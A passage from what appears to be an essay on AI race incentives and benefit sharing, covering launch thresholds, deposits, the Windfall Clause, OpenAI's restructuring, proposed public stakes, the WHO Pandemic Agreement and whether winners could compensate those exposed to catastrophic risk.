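In this example, the rivals race for any prize above $12.5 billion. A rival that could decide alone, without fearing the other, would launch only for more than $37.5 billion, and a planner who counted both rivals' losses would require $62.5 billion. If D rises to $1 trillion, the last two thresholds rise to $262.5 billion and $512.5 billion, while the first stays the same. A bigger catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rivals launch against their own interests.

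The result gets worse if each rival believes its own system is safer. Suppose each thinks its own launch has an 80% chance of being safe and the other's only 75%. Winning then seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to hurry. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the smallest prize worth racing for falls from $12.5 billion to $6.25 billion.

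The cancellation assumes that each developer's rival would launch at the same moment and with the same risk, which may not be true of real rivals. Suppose the rival were a year behind, and a further year of research would cut the risk from 20% to 15%. At D = $100 billion the leader in the example would still launch, but at $1 trillion it would wait, because waiting would leave it with an expected loss of $150 billion instead of $186 billion. So danger can restrain a developer with a comfortable lead. The paper also accepts that a leader could take more care if inspectors could show that its rival was far behind, but it warns that a rival shown to be losing might rush out an unsafe system at the end.

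The paper proposes two remedies. The first is for developers to put up a large deposit before launching, which they lose if they launch without a safety certificate. Removing the problem entirely would take a deposit of twice D, which according to the paper nobody could pay if D means global ruin, though a smaller deposit would still help. The second is for rivals to agree to share the prize. In the paper's example, the race stops being premature if the loser gets at least 40% of the value, and the necessary share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse.

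This kind of sharing wouldn't help a farmer in Malawi, because S goes to the other racer. The model includes only the two racers, and its "social planner" adds up only their losses. If a public fund instead took half of each rival's profits after costs, the gains from being first and from being second would shrink in the same proportion, so the rivals would have the same incentive to race as before. Two governments could therefore divide the gains fairly between themselves and exclude everyone else, or pay generously into a fund for the poor and race as hard as ever. Slowing down and sharing with the world would need separate agreements, or one treaty that covers both.

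### Who has promised what

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed in 2020, was the first detailed plan for sharing AI's profits with the world. A company would promise by contract to give away part of any profits that reached a noticeable share of world output. In their illustrative schedule, the company would give 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at $120 trillion, a company earning $1 trillion a year would owe about $9 billion, and one earning $5 trillion would owe about $770 billion, or roughly $94 per person worldwide. The idea appeals because signing costs almost nothing today, when no company earns anything like that. No leading AI company has publicly adopted it.

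OpenAI began with a stronger commitment. From 2019 it capped its investors' profits, at 100 times their money for the earliest, and everything beyond the cap would have gone to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it restructured, removing the caps and giving the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about a quarter of the shares. Those shares may be worth more to the foundation than the old arrangement unless profits become enormous. But the cap was meant to share enormous profits, and OpenAI removed it before earning any.

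The OpenAI Foundation's stated mission is to ensure that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". At the end of 2025, it still controlled OpenAI and held about $167 billion in the company's equity and share rights (EconoTimes, 2026). Shared equally among everyone alive, that comes to about $20 each, enough for six months of generic lenacapavir. The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its holdings, though it had existed in its new form for only two months. Its spending has since grown. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets that researchers elsewhere can use. As with an open model, a donor can't easily withdraw open data later.

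The foundation's control of OpenAI matters more than its money. If OpenAI's systems discovered a treatment for ageing, the foundation's board could insist on licences for poor countries. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could object if the board betrayed the foundation's mission, but people in Malawi could not sue.

Amodei wrote in early 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had personally pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That could be a great deal of money, but a pledge to donate shares doesn't determine who will get a medicine.

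Politicians have proposed taking a share by law. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of the big AI companies (Hale 2026, *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*). Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, values that portfolio at $7 trillion, or about $20,000 per American. President Trump has also considered giving Americans shares in AI companies, though Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that no legal mechanism for this exists. The following month, Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, described talks about a much smaller share. At a valuation of $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $125 per American.

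All of these funds would leave out everyone who lives outside the United States. They might also make a race more likely. A government that owned half of the leading companies would profit when they moved fast, and it would be regulating its own investment. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a partner to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition.

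International plans are weaker still. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to give poorer countries access to computing power, data and AI models, but the fund would rely on voluntary contributions. The table compares these schemes with the Pandemic Agreement, which comes closest to a binding promise to share medicine.

| Scheme | Who has a duty | What they owe | When | Who can enforce it |
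|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign; no leading one has | A rising share of very large profits | When profits pass 0.1% of world output | Courts, if the contract lets someone sue |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its board | Spending and control in line with its mission | No fixed date | Two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The co-founders | 80% of their wealth | No fixed date | Probably nobody |
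| Sanders's public fund | Large AI companies, if Congress passes it | Half of their shares | Once it is law | The US government |
| OpenAI's 5% stake | Nobody yet | 5% of its shares | Only under discussion | Nobody yet |
| UN global fund for AI | Nobody | Voluntary contributions | No fixed date | Nobody |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | States that ratify it and manufacturers that sign contracts | About a fifth of the vaccines, tests and drugs they make | In a pandemic, once it is in force | Still in dispute |

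None of these schemes yet obliges anyone to give a treatment for ageing to a particular person by a particular date.

### The Pandemic Agreement as a test

WHO member states adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. Its central bargain is that countries quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses, and companies that use them share what they make. Manufacturers that join are supposed to give the WHO access to 20% of their production as they make it, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices.

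Countries left the details to an annex, which they must agree on before they can ratify the agreement. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the dispute. More than 80 states, many of them African, want standard contracts that attach enforceable duties to a virus sample from the start. The European Union and other rich countries reply that strict terms at the earliest stage of research would slow it down and burden small companies, and that users would look for ways around the system. In May 2026 the member states gave themselves another year and told the negotiators to produce legally binding contracts that manufacturers would sign with the WHO. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reports that they promised again in November to finish by May 2027. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes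 effect. The United States, which has left the WHO, is unlikely to be among them.

This is a discouraging precedent. Vaccines already have a price and a market, every government had just seen the harm of failing to share them during COVID-19, and the rich countries would give up only a fifth of the supply. A promise to share superintelligence would cover products nobody has seen, and whoever broke it would gain far more.

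Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, a briefing for the negotiators, argues that control over virus samples gives poor countries little leverage, because a company can get the same virus or its sequence elsewhere. Love would instead enforce sharing when a company asks permission to sell its product, since governments can always refuse. A treatment for ageing would need the same permission. The United States and the European Union could make approval conditional on the maker licensing the treatment to manufacturers for poor countries, and no maker would want to lose those markets. Malawi could make the same demand, but it would have less force because a company could do without Malawi's market.

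The governments with leverage over AI developers aren't the ones whose citizens need them to use it. Government pressure would also stop working if a developer gained a decisive advantage over every state, because it could then ignore regulators. Sharing would then depend on arrangements made before launch, such as joint control of the system by several countries or the automatic release of treatment designs.

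### Could the winners pay the losers?

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed tests for judging changes that help some people and harm others. On the version now usually called the Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The winners don't have to pay, so a new railway worth $10 million to its passengers passes the test even if it costs a village $1 million in noise and lost land and the villagers receive nothing.

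The exclusive version of the two-group case easily passes the test of possible compensation. At a 10% risk, each person due to die at 80 gains 1,210 expected years and each person due to die at 60 loses three. Some of that gain could surely compensate for the loss. But the possibility of payment doesn't make the villagers who lose their land better off, or the people due to die at 60. Unlike possible compensation, actual compensation can answer a complaint about unfairness, because it can turn a gain for some into a gain for everyone.

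Compensation after a launch wouldn't work. If the launch succeeds, the only loss the excluded group can point to is the danger it went through, and if it fails, nobody is left to pay or be paid. A promise to share the gains would therefore pay out only if the catastrophe didn't happen. *Strategic Preemption* calls for deposits before a launch for the same reason, since after the worst outcome there would be "no one alive to pay out".

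People can still be compensated for the risk of death, though not for death itself, if they get something whose expected value makes the gamble worth taking. If only life expectancy counts, the compensation can be small. At a 10% risk, a lottery that gave the treatment to one in 410 excluded people would make up for the three expected years each of them stands to lose. Hardly anyone would call that fair. After a successful launch, 409 of every 410 would have run the risk and received nothing, while everyone in the other group lived for centuries. Compensation that leaves people no worse off lets the winners keep nearly all of the gain, which is Nozick's complaint about paying victims only for their loss.

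### What a credible promise would settle

A promise to share would meet the complaint about access if it covered the treatment itself, gave a date, and bound whoever controlled the AI after the launch. A promise of money would do less, because money can't buy a treatment that its owner won't sell. The promise also has to be believable, and theories of justice differ greatly on how much that matters. For the two-group case, the table shows the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching, given different probabilities that the people due to die at 60 will get the promised treatment.

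| Chance that the promise is kept | Life expectancy of the group due to die at 60 | Strong priority for the worst off (minus one over lifetime years) | Shortfall below 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 98% | 43% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 96% | 35% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 82% | 26% | 1.4% |
| None | 0% | 24% | 0% |

Someone who counts only expected years of life should value a promise with an even chance of being kept nearly as much as a certain one. To a sufficientarian who measures how far people's lives fall short of 70 years, the uncertain promise is worth about half as much as the certain one. The promises companies have made so far would persuade only people who accept weak assurances.

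Other objections would remain even if everyone believed the promise to share. The right-hand column never rises above 12.5%, because the remaining objection is to people dying at 30, and sharing the medicine doesn't bring them back. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose people to a serious chance of being killed for benefits they never asked for would also still object, just as giving neighbours shares in a dangerous factory wouldn't give its owner the right to poison them.

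The promise to share would give people terms they might reasonably accept, and it would make it much easier to meet Hansson's condition that a system of risks must work to the advantage of each person exposed. But the people at risk would not have consented until they accepted those terms, so they would still need a way to say yes or no.

Sharing the benefits doesn't make a race safer. If two firms skip their last six months of tests, the extra danger is the same whether the resulting medicines go to a few people or to everyone.
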